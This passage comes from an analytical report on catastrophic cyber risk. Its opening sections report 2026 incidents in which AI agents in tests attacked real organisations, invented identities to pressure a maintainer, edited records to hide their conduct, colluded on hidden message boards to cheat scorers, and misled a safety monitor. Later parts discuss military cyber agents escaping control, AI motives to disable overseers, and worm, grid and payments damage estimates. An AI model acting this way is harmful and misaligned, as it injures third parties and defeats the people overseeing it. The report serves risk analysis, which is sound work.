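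The finding of no concealment also applies only to the four incidents, not to Mythos 5 in general. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs with internet access deliberately switched on. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged it. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

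AISI accepts some of the blame. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet in this way, and a mistake in some of the prompts made the exercise look impossible to solve as intended. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

A follow-up in October weakens the explanation that the model was confused. AISI found that the model carried on even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). When Anthropic replayed the same incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, which suggests that the problem is partly specific to Mythos 5.

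Anthropic partly attributes this recklessness to a change in how it trained Mythos 5. It removed some training that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, because employees found the resulting version more usable, and it now calls that a mistake. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third of runs, though only when they correctly described the environment as fake in their reasoning. Training therefore seems to affect recklessness, but the newer models' rates are still too high to be reassuring.

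Many more agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test, and that about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents tried to alter the records of what they had done, although they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never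 meant to release.

One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot". In a post about the AISI case, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The comparison fits most of these cases, in which an agent pursued its assigned task by means that nobody wanted.

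Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins. In August, Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems during a test. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini guessed a password to get into one company, which had the same name as a fictional target, and used login details left publicly visible online to get into the other two.

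The testing firm Irregular ran the exercises in which the Anthropic, Meta and Google models broke out, and said that Meta's case came from the same fault as Anthropic's. The number of companies affected is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do this elsewhere. The incidents do show that models from all three developers attacked third parties when given a hacking exercise and an open connection.

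According to *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026), Google did not accept that its case showed misalignment, arguing that the model had stopped. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but when Anthropic reran that incident, the model continued the attack in most of the replays, and the company concluded that the good outcome may have been luck. A single run in which a model stops is therefore weak evidence of what it would usually do.

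The agents in these incidents stole data, and in one case deleted some, but none released a worm. The incidents are evidence that capable agents will attack real systems without permission, which is one condition an accidental outbreak would require.

### Military agents

AI safety researchers have worried for years about people losing control of an AI system. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that most accounts of how this would happen are vague. They single out Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who argued that a superintelligent system might pursue its goals with no regard for human welfare and that nobody could contain it once it existed. Later writers added that such a system might use cyberattacks. Dubber and Lazar object that none of this explains how the system would cause large-scale damage,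 so it gives governments little to act on.

Dubber and Lazar expect states to build military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out operations with no human involvement. States already threaten one another's power, fuel and water systems because disrupting civilian life is an effective form of pressure, and these agents would serve the same purpose. A small country might also want an agent that would retaliate by itself if an enemy had killed the country's leaders, as some Cold War planners imagined for nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind could lead states to use these agents before testing them properly.

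An agent might escape during development, or a state might release one and be unable to recall it. Dubber and Lazar regard a rogue military robot as closer to an industrial accident than a catastrophe, because it eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. Software has no such limit, and an agent with copies in many countries could survive the loss of any one copy. Dubber and Lazar think removing it completely might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

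They consider the objection that AI agents are too brittle to work unsupervised against an enemy trying to mislead them. They reply that computer networks are unusually orderly, since traffic follows published rules, and that WannaCry and NotPetya spread worldwide with no ability to adapt. Those worms are a poor example because they spread so well by using EternalBlue, which worked on a huge number of nearly identical machines. That tells us little about an agent that has to cope with varied ones. Guan's experiment, published a year later, supports their point much better.

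Another objection is that copies of a large AI model would be easy to detect. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without being detected promptly, as in the Anthem and MOVEit breaches. These breaches show that monitoring is patchy, but not that a worldwide network of agents could stay hidden once governments were looking for it.

When the argument was made, its weakest part was the agent's ability to choose its own course through a long operation. Reliable software for this was described only as a possibility. Two models have since completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in some attempts, which has narrowed that gap. Public evidence of a fully autonomous military agent in use was also lacking in 2025. The argument still rests on what states would be tempted to build.

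A great advantage of Dubber and Lazar's scenario is that it doesn't depend on a theory of why an AI would want to destroy infrastructure, since the agent's makers would have built it for that purpose. The agent would fail by attacking the wrong country or continuing after they told it to stop. NotPetya did something similar without AI when it spread from Ukraine to companies in Russia itself. The scenario therefore concerns reckless governments as much as misaligned AI.

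### Whether an AI would have reason to destroy computers

An AI system would need a motive of its own to launch such an attack deliberately. The usual argument is that a system with aims its developers would reject has a reason to avoid being retrained or switched off. Disabling the computers they use to monitor it would give it time. Disabling rival AI systems, or the security firms most likely to find its copies, might do the same.

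A worm like NotPetya would be a poor way to achieve this, because it would hit bystanders as well as enemies. An AI system depends on chips in data centres, on electricity and network connections, and on the people and companies that maintain all of these. A worldwide wiper would damage this infrastructure along with its opponents' systems. In the case of Guan's worm, the infected machines also ran the model that planned its attacks, so wiping all of them would have left it with no way to plan more.

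An AI system that needed computing power would generally gain more by using other people's machines than by ruining them. The result would look like a botnet or a spying operation, and Halstead and Righetti's estimates exclude both. An attack meant to disable someone would probably be narrow, since disabling a few defenders does not require encrypting the files of a million unrelated people. It could be far more dangerous than its repair costs would indicate, which is another reason dollar losses are a poor measure of this version of the scenario.

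The argument from dependence isn't conclusive, because a system's aims might not require it to keep running. A retaliatory weapon, for example, might have an aim that it could complete once and for all. A system with its own protected supply of computing power would also have less to lose. A system might also misjudge where a worm would stop, given that Mythos 5 held a false conclusion about its surroundings through more than a thousand actions. Still, dependence on computers makes a worldwide data-damaging worm a less natural choice for a misaligned AI than for an angry person or a state at war, who don't run on the computers it would damage.

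Where investigators have reported why agents broke in, the break-in helped the agents finish an exercise or cheat on it. The incidents so far do not show that agents have a motive of their own for such attacks. The strongest evidence of a separate aim would be an agent that kept attacking when doing so could no longer help with its task, or that attacked when nobody had given it a hacking task. An agent that used its access to keep copies of itself running where its developers could not reach them would also be stronger evidence than one that took the hidden information and stopped.

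Concealment does not by itself show that an agent has an aim of its own. The agent in AISI's test hid its tracks to get its code accepted, and many of OpenAI's agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. An agent that hid its conduct from the people able to shut it down, even though this hurt its performance on the task, would be much stronger evidence of such an aim.

Investigators also cannot rely on a model's written reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 record, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. The monitor flagged about half of them when the reasoning was removed.

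Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight ordinary models it tested carried the attack out. A version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tests did so in 38 per cent of runs. This suggests that a model that learns to cheat in training can go on to hack without any larger goal. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that outside researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples to establish the cause of a real incident. METR adds that removing parts of the training data and observing what changes would help further. The METR and Redwood investigators at OpenAI worked from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week in July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May.

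## How much damage a worldwide worm could do

A worldwide worm would cost its victims much the same whether a criminal, a state or an AI system released it. The best evidence of that cost is still the losses from WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, because the published figures for the email worms of the early 2000s are too unreliable to use. Even the 2017 figures need care, because most were published without the calculations behind them.

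### What the 2017 attacks cost

The best-known estimate of NotPetya's damage, at least $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, the Trump administration's most senior cybersecurity official at the time. Nobody has published a calculation behind it. Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature for an estimate with a stated method and found only one, *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020). It covers both the losses of infected firms and the losses those firms passed on to their customers. The three economists worked at the US Federal Reserve, and a finance journal published the final version in 2023.

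They first looked for infected firms in company filings, some 4,500 newspaper articles and a book about the attack. They found eight large public companies, whose reported losses totaled $1.8 billion. These included $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk.

Crosignani and colleagues next looked for indirect losses. A manufacturer that shipped its goods with Maersk might lose money even though its own computers were fine. They used a database of supply relationships to find 233 customers of the eight firms, then compared each customer's profits with those of firms of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from any of the eight. This method is called difference-in-differences. If the two groups' profits moved together before the attack and then diverged, the attack is the most likely explanation.

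Relative to the comparison firms, the customers' annual profits fell by 1.3 per cent of their assets, about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned. Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' loss at $7.3 billion, which they call conservative. Adding the eight firms' own losses gives $9.1 billion, four-fifths of which fell on the customers. The researchers found no significant loss among the eight firms' suppliers or the customers' own customers.

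The total could be too high. If a retailer could not get biscuits from Mondelez and bought them from a rival, the sale was not lost to the economy as a whole. The comparison firms may also have picked up some of the affected customers' business, which would widen the measured gap without adding harm. Some sales were delayed rather than lost. Beiersdorf, a German skincare company, moved €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next. The total also combines the eight firms' figures, which are mainly lost revenue and repair costs, with the $7.3 billion, which is lost profit.

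It could equally be too low. Crosignani and colleagues left out all firms in Ukraine and Russia, as well as government agencies and hospitals everywhere, because they had no comparable data on them. Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti roughly correct for these omissions and get about $17 billion. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost the country 0.5 per cent of its GDP, which would add only about half a billion dollars.

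The estimated 1.3-point fall in profits is also statistically uncertain. It is only about twice its standard error, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no fall to one of about 2.5 points. If the dollar loss scales with the fall in profits, the customers could have lost anywhere from under $1 billion to about $14 billion.

Halstead and Righetti also made an estimate based on the minister's claim. They divided the Ukrainian loss by the number of Ukrainian infections, which gave about $1,100 per machine, then scaled this up for richer countries to get $2.6 billion worldwide. They trust this estimate less, with good reason, since the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such sums "rather arbitrary calculations". They estimate that NotPetya caused $3 billion to $10 billion in damage and consider the upper end the better guess.

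No equivalent study exists for WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti estimated an upper limit on its cost by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which they put at about $17,000. WannaCry did less damage to each machine, and victims could sometimes recover their files, so its 230,000 infections should have cost at most $4 billion. They also scaled up losses from the National Health Service in England, where one academic study found losses of about £6 million in hospitals and a government report found £92 million overall. This gave them a best guess of $1 billion worldwide, in which they say they have little confidence. Others have claimed $8 billion. Halstead and Righetti traced that number to an insurance analytics company but could not find the calculations behind it.

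The analysis that follows depends heavily on the figure of $17,000 per infected machine. It appears to be the Crosignani total in 2023 dollars, $11.3 billion, divided by about 664,000 infections. It therefore leaves out losses in Ukraine but counts the infections there, which make up most of the total. Outside Ukraine the cost per infected machine must have been several times higher, at least among the multinationals that supplied the data.

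### How a worm spreads

To extrapolate from the 2017 attacks to a worldwide one, researchers need to estimate how many machines a worm would reach, and they usually do this with a model from epidemiology. In *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022), Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues describe the standard versions of this model and fit them to recordings of WannaCry spreading among 51 virtual machines. That network was far too small to show how fast a worm crosses the internet, but the model is simple and useful.

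The model sorts machines into three groups. *S* is the number a worm could still infect, *I* is the number it has infected, and *R* is the number that are clean and can't catch it again. *N* is the total. In each hour:

new infections = β × I × S/N

machines removed = μ × I

Here β is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per hour if every target were vulnerable. The fraction S/N reduces this rate because some of the machines the worm tries are already infected or immune. The constant μ is the share of infected machines that owners clean up or disconnect each hour.

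At the start, nearly every target is available, so S/N is close to 1 and the number of infections grows exponentially, doubling roughly every 0.69/(β − μ) hours. As the worm uses up its targets, more of its attempts are wasted and growth slows. A graph of total infections over time is therefore S-shaped.

The *reproduction number* is how many others each infected machine infects before somebody removes it. In this model it is β/μ multiplied by the share of machines that are vulnerable. The outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Like a vaccine, a patch moves machines out of *S* before the worm arrives. If each infected machine would otherwise infect three others, patching half of all machines lowers the number to 1.5, so the worm still spreads. Patching more than two-thirds stops it.

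Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry's infections were doubling every 1.2 hours before Marcus Hutchins registered the kill-switch address. In the model, that gives an infection rate β of about 0.58 per hour, assuming nobody was yet cleaning up machines. If owners took a day on average to disconnect an infected machine, the reproduction number would be about 14, and patches would have to cover some 93 per cent of machines to stop the worm. If owners took an hour and a half, the reproduction number would be below 1 even without patches. Neither large organisations nor the world as a whole react that quickly by hand.

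This assumes every machine can reach every other, which is reasonable for an office network but not for the internet. Chernikova and colleagues therefore also ran their model on networks where each machine can reach only some of the others. The condition for an outbreak then depends on how densely the machines are connected, which they measure by the largest eigenvalue of the table recording which machines can reach which. Sparse networks with long paths between machines had smaller outbreaks.

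### Why the total is unlikely to be trillions

If WannaCry had not had a kill switch and no patch had existed, six more hours at the same pace would have meant five doublings, from 230,000 infections to about 7 million. (Halstead and Righetti show 8 million because of rounding.) Thirteen hours instead of six would have been enough to infect all of the roughly 400 million Windows computers that were open to this kind of attack. Kryptos Logic, the security company where Hutchins worked, claimed that the kill switch prevented 14 million to 16 million infections and reinfections.

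Halstead and Righetti assume that WannaCry cost $2 billion, or nearly $9,000 per infection, and multiply these infections by that amount. Six extra hours would then cost $66 billion, ten would cost $674 billion, and thirteen would cost $3.9 trillion, nearly 5 per cent of the world's output in 2017. They present these figures as naive extrapolations and think the upper ones are much too high.

The 1.2-hour doubling time for WannaCry is doubtful. Starting from a single machine, that pace gives only about 57 infections after seven hours, so the worm must have started from thousands of machines or spread much faster in its first hours. If the pace had already changed once, it could easily have changed again.

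The shortage of targets has only a limited effect on the damage. With 400 million vulnerable machines, the S-curve is almost the same as simple doubling for the first six hours. After thirteen hours it reaches about 200 million machines, half as many as simple doubling predicts. At $9,000 each, that would still cost almost $2 trillion, so any large reduction would have to come from other factors.

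The longer an attack lasts, the more organisations disconnect their machines or install a fix, which removes infected machines faster (raising μ) and leaves fewer vulnerable ones (reducing *S*). Halstead and Righetti think this makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. But disconnecting also causes losses. During WannaCry, uninfected parts of the National Health Service turned off their email as a precaution, which disrupted their work. A fast response would therefore reduce infections by more than it reduced losses.

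Losses probably don't grow in proportion to infections. A company may have to stop work when a tenth of its computers fail, so the failure of the rest would add much less damage. Technicians who have worked out how to clean a million machines can use the same method on the next million. Halstead and Righetti suggest that this makes damage above $100 billion less plausible, though they call this a guess.

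Some evidence from NotPetya suggests instead that the cost per infected firm might rise with the size of the outbreak, at least up to a point. Crosignani and colleagues found that an infected supplier's customers lost profit if they had fewer than five suppliers in that supplier's industry, but not if they had five or more. Buyers could switch because most suppliers were still working. If a worm hit many shipping lines at once, a manufacturer that normally used several of them might have no alternative, and there would be fewer working rivals to take over the lost sales. Technicians and replacement computers would also run short. The cost per machine within each firm might still fall.

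Halstead and Righetti made two other rough estimates. Applying Ukraine's loss of 0.5 per cent of GDP to the whole world gives $408 billion. Ukrainian officials also claimed that NotPetya destroyed 5 per cent of the country's computers. Replacing the same share worldwide would mean buying 100 million computers at an assumed $500 each, which comes to $50 billion, though Halstead and Righetti report $25 billion. Either figure is probably too low for a worm of that size because it leaves out lost business.

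### The Bashe scenarios

The most detailed estimate of the damage a worldwide worm could do is CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019). It describes a hypothetical ransomware outbreak in which a criminal group sends out an infected email, and the malware encrypts nearly 30 million devices within 24 hours. CyRiM was a research project in Singapore backed by Lloyd's of London and other insurance firms, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies did the modelling.

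The Cambridge team estimated how many firms of each size there were in each industry, covering countries with 92 per cent of the world's output. They gave each industry a score for its vulnerability to malware. A firm's size and its industry's score determined its chance of infection, which was between 1 and 9 per cent in the mildest version. The score also determined how much of the firm's network the malware would reach. For each infected firm, the team multiplied the revenue lost per day by the length of the outage, up to 30 days. They added $350 per device for cleaning up and a small amount for ransoms. They then used a table of trade between industries to estimate the losses of firms that were not infected.

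In the first of three versions, S1, the malware works on one operating system. In S2 it works on two, and in X1 it also deletes backups and reaches more companies.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices with a targeted operating system | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Machines encrypted (S2 and X1 inferred by Halstead and Righetti) | 30 million | 60 million | 73 million |
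| Direct losses | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect losses | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |
| Total per machine | $2,800 | $2,600 | $2,600 |

CyRiM calls all three versions unlikely but plausible, and says that even X1 is not an upper limit. It estimates that they would cost 8 to 19 times as much as NotPetya. Large companies account for most of the losses, because in the model the biggest firms have more than 1,500 times the daily revenue of small ones. The United States therefore loses more than Europe in every version, although Europe has more infected companies.

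The cost per machine is less than a sixth of the $17,000 that Halstead and Righetti derive from NotPetya. They take this as some evidence that their own extrapolations are too high, but nearly all of the gap comes from indirect losses. Direct losses per infected machine are fairly close, at about $2,700 for NotPetya (from a total of $1.8 billion) and about $2,000 for S1. Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya's indirect losses were four times its direct losses, while in CyRiM's model indirect losses are less than half of direct losses.

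If S1 had NotPetya's ratio, it would cost nearly $300 billion instead of $85 billion, which is probably too much. The eight firms that NotPetya hit included a shipping line and a parcel carrier on which thousands of other firms depended, and most of CyRiM's 250,000 companies have far fewer firms depending on them. Some of the customers' losses may also have been direct damage that nobody reported. Gofman (2020) lists connected computer systems among the ways an attack can spread between trading partners. But CyRiM does not explain its multiplier in enough detail for anyone to check it, and NotPetya is the only real attack for which economists have measured one.

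CyRiM's limits on spread also look cautious in places. CyRiM assumes that in most infected companies the malware reaches well under 40 per cent of the machines, whereas NotPetya infected 90 per cent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and WannaCry infected 90 per cent of those at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. Maersk nearly lost all its data, and could rebuild partly because a blackout in Ghana had cut off one backup server just before NotPetya arrived. The Bashe malware also gets in only if somebody opens an email, which neither of the 2017 worms required.

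X1's total loss is 21 per cent higher than S2's, but it also infects 22 per cent more companies, so the average loss per company is almost identical in the two versions, even though the malware in X1 destroys the backups. CyRiM says that these firms suffer permanent damage, yet the economic model seems to include no extra loss for it. For a worm that wipes data, $193 billion could therefore be an underestimate even if CyRiM is right about how far it would spread.

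Other assumptions raise the total. One is that the malware works on two operating systems covering 97 per cent of the world's devices, which few attackers could achieve. Even S1, which Halstead and Righetti consider the closest to a worst-case WannaCry, assumes twice as large a share of vulnerable machines.

### What a worm might cost today

This is how Halstead and Righetti reach their figure of around $100 billion for the worst versions of the 2017 worms. For a worm released today they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, with the upper figure taken from the Bashe scenarios. (Their risk model starts lower, at $1 billion.)

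They don't raise the upper limit to account for today's larger and more computerised economy, because security has improved. Microsoft said it knew of no WannaCry infections on Windows 10, then its newest system, and that Windows 10 prevented or limited NotPetya. Older security software looked for the code of known malware, so it missed anything new. Current products watch for suspicious behaviour, such as an office computer suddenly probing every other machine on the network, which can catch a worm nobody has seen before.

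It is unclear how much these improvements would help against a worm built by a very capable AI system. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that judging this would require knowledge of the best offensive tools, much of which is classified. Newer defences are also unevenly spread, so an average improvement does little to protect a hospital with ten-year-old equipment.

The $150 billion ceiling doesn't account for inflation. CyRiM calculated its totals in 2019, and Halstead and Righetti repeat them unadjusted. By Halstead and Righetti's own conversion, prices have risen by about a third since 2017, so S2 would now cost roughly $200 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the worst plausible worm would be close to that threshold, and adjusting for inflation is enough to move it across.

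Specialists seem to think that a worm could reach more machines than CyRiM assumed. *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* summarises a survey of 93 cybersecurity experts that the risk-modelling company CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re published in 2025. Most respondents thought that a severe malware attack could infect a quarter of the world's systems. According to ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*, they considered an attack of that size shocking but possible, and one that infected 10 per cent surprising but more likely. They expected such an outbreak to take up to a week to reach 5 per cent of systems, and thought 12 hours extreme but possible. Another attack on the scale of WannaCry or NotPetya would not surprise them.

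Not every infected system would be fully compromised, however. The experts thought that if a worm infected a quarter of the world's systems, "only 15%" might be fully compromised, and none foresaw an attack that fully compromised more than half of all systems. CyberCube and Munich Re do not make clear whether the 15% refers to all systems or only to the infected ones. If the world has about 2 billion computers, 15% of all systems is 300 million machines, and 15% of the infected ones is 75 million. The smaller number almost matches CyRiM's X1 scenario. At CyRiM's cost per machine, the larger would mean nearly $800 billion in losses.

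The survey only weakly supports a total that high. The organisers asked people to consider extreme outcomes, so respondents described what they could imagine rather than what they expected. The question covered all malware, including spyware and other programs that leave data intact. Respondents came disproportionately from the United States and from large organisations. Still, their answers are a reason not to treat CyRiM's 73 million machines as the most a worm could reach.

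### Harm that the totals leave out

CyRiM's totals include private healthcare companies, which lose $10 billion in S1, more than any industry except retail. But neither CyRiM nor Crosignani and colleagues counted public hospitals, and WannaCry's best-documented victim was a public health service. The worm disrupted a third of hospital trusts in England, and five hospitals that provided emergency care had to send patients elsewhere. Staff rearranged 139 appointments for people who might have had cancer. The £92 million bill doesn't measure how the delays affected those patients.

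Patients can also be harmed when a worm disrupts companies whose losses are in the totals. After NotPetya, Merck could not supply some vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the software company Nuance could not run the transcription service that hospitals used for doctors' notes. Crosignani and colleagues count the two firms' $762 million in lost sales and repair costs, but not the consequences for people waiting for a vaccine or a medical record.

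CyRiM's scenario includes patients who die because the attack delays their treatment, but it gives no death toll. S1 would encrypt about 130 times as many machines as WannaCry did, so it could well pass California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Dollar totals also understate harm in poorer countries. Ukraine's income per person in 2017 was 5–10% of that in the other countries NotPetya affected, so even a crippling loss there adds little to an international total. By its finance minister's estimate, Ukraine lost less in dollars than Merck, although the worm wiped a tenth of the country's computers.

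## How worms compare with attacks on power grids, payments and shared software

Halstead and Righetti think the worst versions of the 2017 worms could have cost around $100 billion. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* covers an attack on the American electricity system that does the same damage, so the two attacks are easy to compare. The evidence on payments and shared software is rougher, and consists mainly of a scenario published by an insurance market and an accident in 2024.

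### A blackout that costs $100 billion

GovAI researchers estimate that an attacker would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause about $100 billion in damage. That is about $140 per person per day, a little over half of the average American's daily output.

A week-long blackout affecting a hundred million people has been described as four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. In the best-known attack, in 2015, Russian military hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). If "several" means six, Ukrainians lost about 1.2 million person-hours of electricity. The week-long blackout would cause a loss of 16.8 billion person-hours, 14,000 times as many. By comparison, a $100 billion worm would be only about ten times as costly as NotPetya.

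An attacker could try to cause a long blackout in two ways. One is to physically damage equipment that the grid cannot run without, so that the power stays off until engineers replace it. The other is to set off a cascading blackout, in which the failure of some parts overloads others, and then stop operators from restoring power. A cascade can spread far from a small start, but operators begin restoring power immediately, so the attacker has to keep interfering for days.

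The lack of an elite exploit stops would-be worm makers, but GovAI's researchers found no single missing technical skill that blocks either route. Would-be attackers mostly lack *operational capacity*, the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Halstead and Righetti rate this capacity on a five-step scale. The lowest step is one person with some professional knowledge of security, a few days and up to $1,000. The highest is about 1,000 specialists who work for years with up to $1 billion and a state's resources. Only about five states can mount an operation of that size, including the United States, China and Russia.

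Russia's war in Ukraine fits this explanation. Russia has a strong motive to cut Ukraine's power, but its cyberattacks on the grid have caused only short, limited outages. Its missiles and drones did far more damage. They brought the grid close to collapse in late 2022, mainly by hitting substations and large transformers that are hard to replace.

Other attacks show how much the attacker's resources matter. In 2026 an attack blamed on hackers linked to Iran took a British power plant offline for four days, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Iran-Linked Hackers Blamed for Cyberattack That Shut Down UK Power Plant*. The plant was small, and the government said the wider system was never at risk. The blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026 was more serious. It came as US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and an article from Georgia Tech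 attributes it to manipulation of the systems that control the flow of electricity, not to bombs or cut lines. A leading state can evidently do this to a city during a military operation. GovAI's researchers think that such states may already have the capacity for the $100 billion attack, but that fear of retaliation or escalation would deter them outside a conflict.

Some analysts think the American grid is easier to attack than this suggests. According to an older memo from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), security measures are unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker. The memo cites a scenario from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, in which attackers need to take down only a tenth of the generators they target to cause a widespread blackout. The blackout cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., and causes losses of as much as $1 trillion,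 according to Insurance Journal. This is up to ten times GovAI's figure for about the same number of people, so the estimated cost of a blackout must depend heavily on how long it lasts and which indirect losses the modellers count.

The US power grid is also becoming more exposed because its expansion to keep up with AI gives adversaries more to attack, according to Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official cited in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). When he spoke, in March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of the grid.

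### Whether AI could supply the missing capacity

If attackers mainly lack enough people working together, AI agents might do the work instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that AI could automatically map industrial networks and find their critical control points, which used to take teams of experts. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, warns that an AI system able to carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure could do harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons and might be easier to acquire than they are.

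Computing costs probably wouldn't stop an attacker. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack with Mythos costs $5,000 to $10,000, so a hundred attempts would cost at most $1 million. However, their estimate is for the kind of attack that models have completed on a simulated company network, and attacking a power company's control systems is a different problem. Coordination may not be a lasting obstacle either. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they all attacked one target.

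GovAI argues that AI capable of helping low-skilled people carry out a $100 billion attack on a power grid would probably pose more serious risks in other areas first. It therefore recommends against using this scenario to trigger costly precautions specific to it. GovAI says grid attacks causing $10 billion in damage look "qualitatively easier" and may make a better warning threshold. At the same cost per person as in the $100 billion scenario, such an attack would black out 10 million people for a week. That is still about 1,400 times as disruptive as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, whereas a worm has probably already caused $10 billion in damage.

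*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that human operators also help prevent cyberattacks from causing physical disasters. They can intervene when they see something wrong and help restore service afterwards, whereas a worm encrypts an office computer too quickly for anyone to intervene. Companies lose some of this protection if they replace operators with AI systems, which are themselves vulnerable to attack. AI might also help defenders most at small and medium-sized organisations, which run much of the critical infrastructure and are short of money and expertise.

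A long blackout would probably kill many more people than a worm. Texas health officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when about 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some of them for days. If about 11 million people lived in those homes, the same death rate among 100 million people would mean more than 2,000 deaths. This estimate is crude, because the storm itself caused some of the deaths and a blackout in mild weather would be less deadly. But it suggests that GovAI's scenario could reach the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, even if its economic cost fell below the definition's threshold.

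### Lloyd's payments scenario

In October 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario with a much higher cost. Attackers hide malicious code in software that financial companies use to verify payments, and a routine update carries it to tens of thousands of networks at once. Customers can't pay for goods, banks can't clear payments and lending between banks stops. The attackers then scramble data and divert money to their own accounts, and their work goes undiscovered for months.

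Lloyd's (2023) estimates that a cyber attack on a major payments system would cost the world $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, which Lloyd's describes in *Illuminating cyber crime*. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which modelled the Bashe ransomware scenario, also worked on this one.

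| Version | What happens | Stated frequency | Stated probability | Loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Breaches disable important systems, such as payment platforms | Once in 30 years | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | Self-replicating malware encrypts large numbers of machines and causes a huge data breach | Once in 200 years | 0.50% | About $9 trillion (inferred from the average) |
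| Extreme | A ransomware attack also corrupts transaction records and backups | Once in 1,000 years | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

If the inference is right, the severe Lloyd's version, a data-damaging worm, would cost more than 45 times as much as the worst version of Bashe. Part of the gap arises because Bashe's total covers only firms' direct and indirect losses, while the Lloyd's figure is a fall in world output over five years that includes lost consumer confidence. The target also matters, because a worm that shut down payments would stop even companies with uninfected computers from trading.

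Lloyd's gives 3.32 per cent as the chance of the major version within the next five years, but also describes it as a once-in-30-years event, which implies a 3.3 per cent chance each year, or about 16 per cent over five years. Lloyd's multiplies the average loss by the chance that any of the three versions happens to get an expected loss of $140 billion. If the probabilities are annual, this one kind of attack has an expected loss of $140 billion a year, about twelve times the average yearly loss from all the cyber catastrophes on Johansmeyer's original list. If they cover five years, the expected loss is $28 billion a year, still more than double that average. Lloyd's says that none of the three versions has ever happened, so the probabilities rest largely on judgment.

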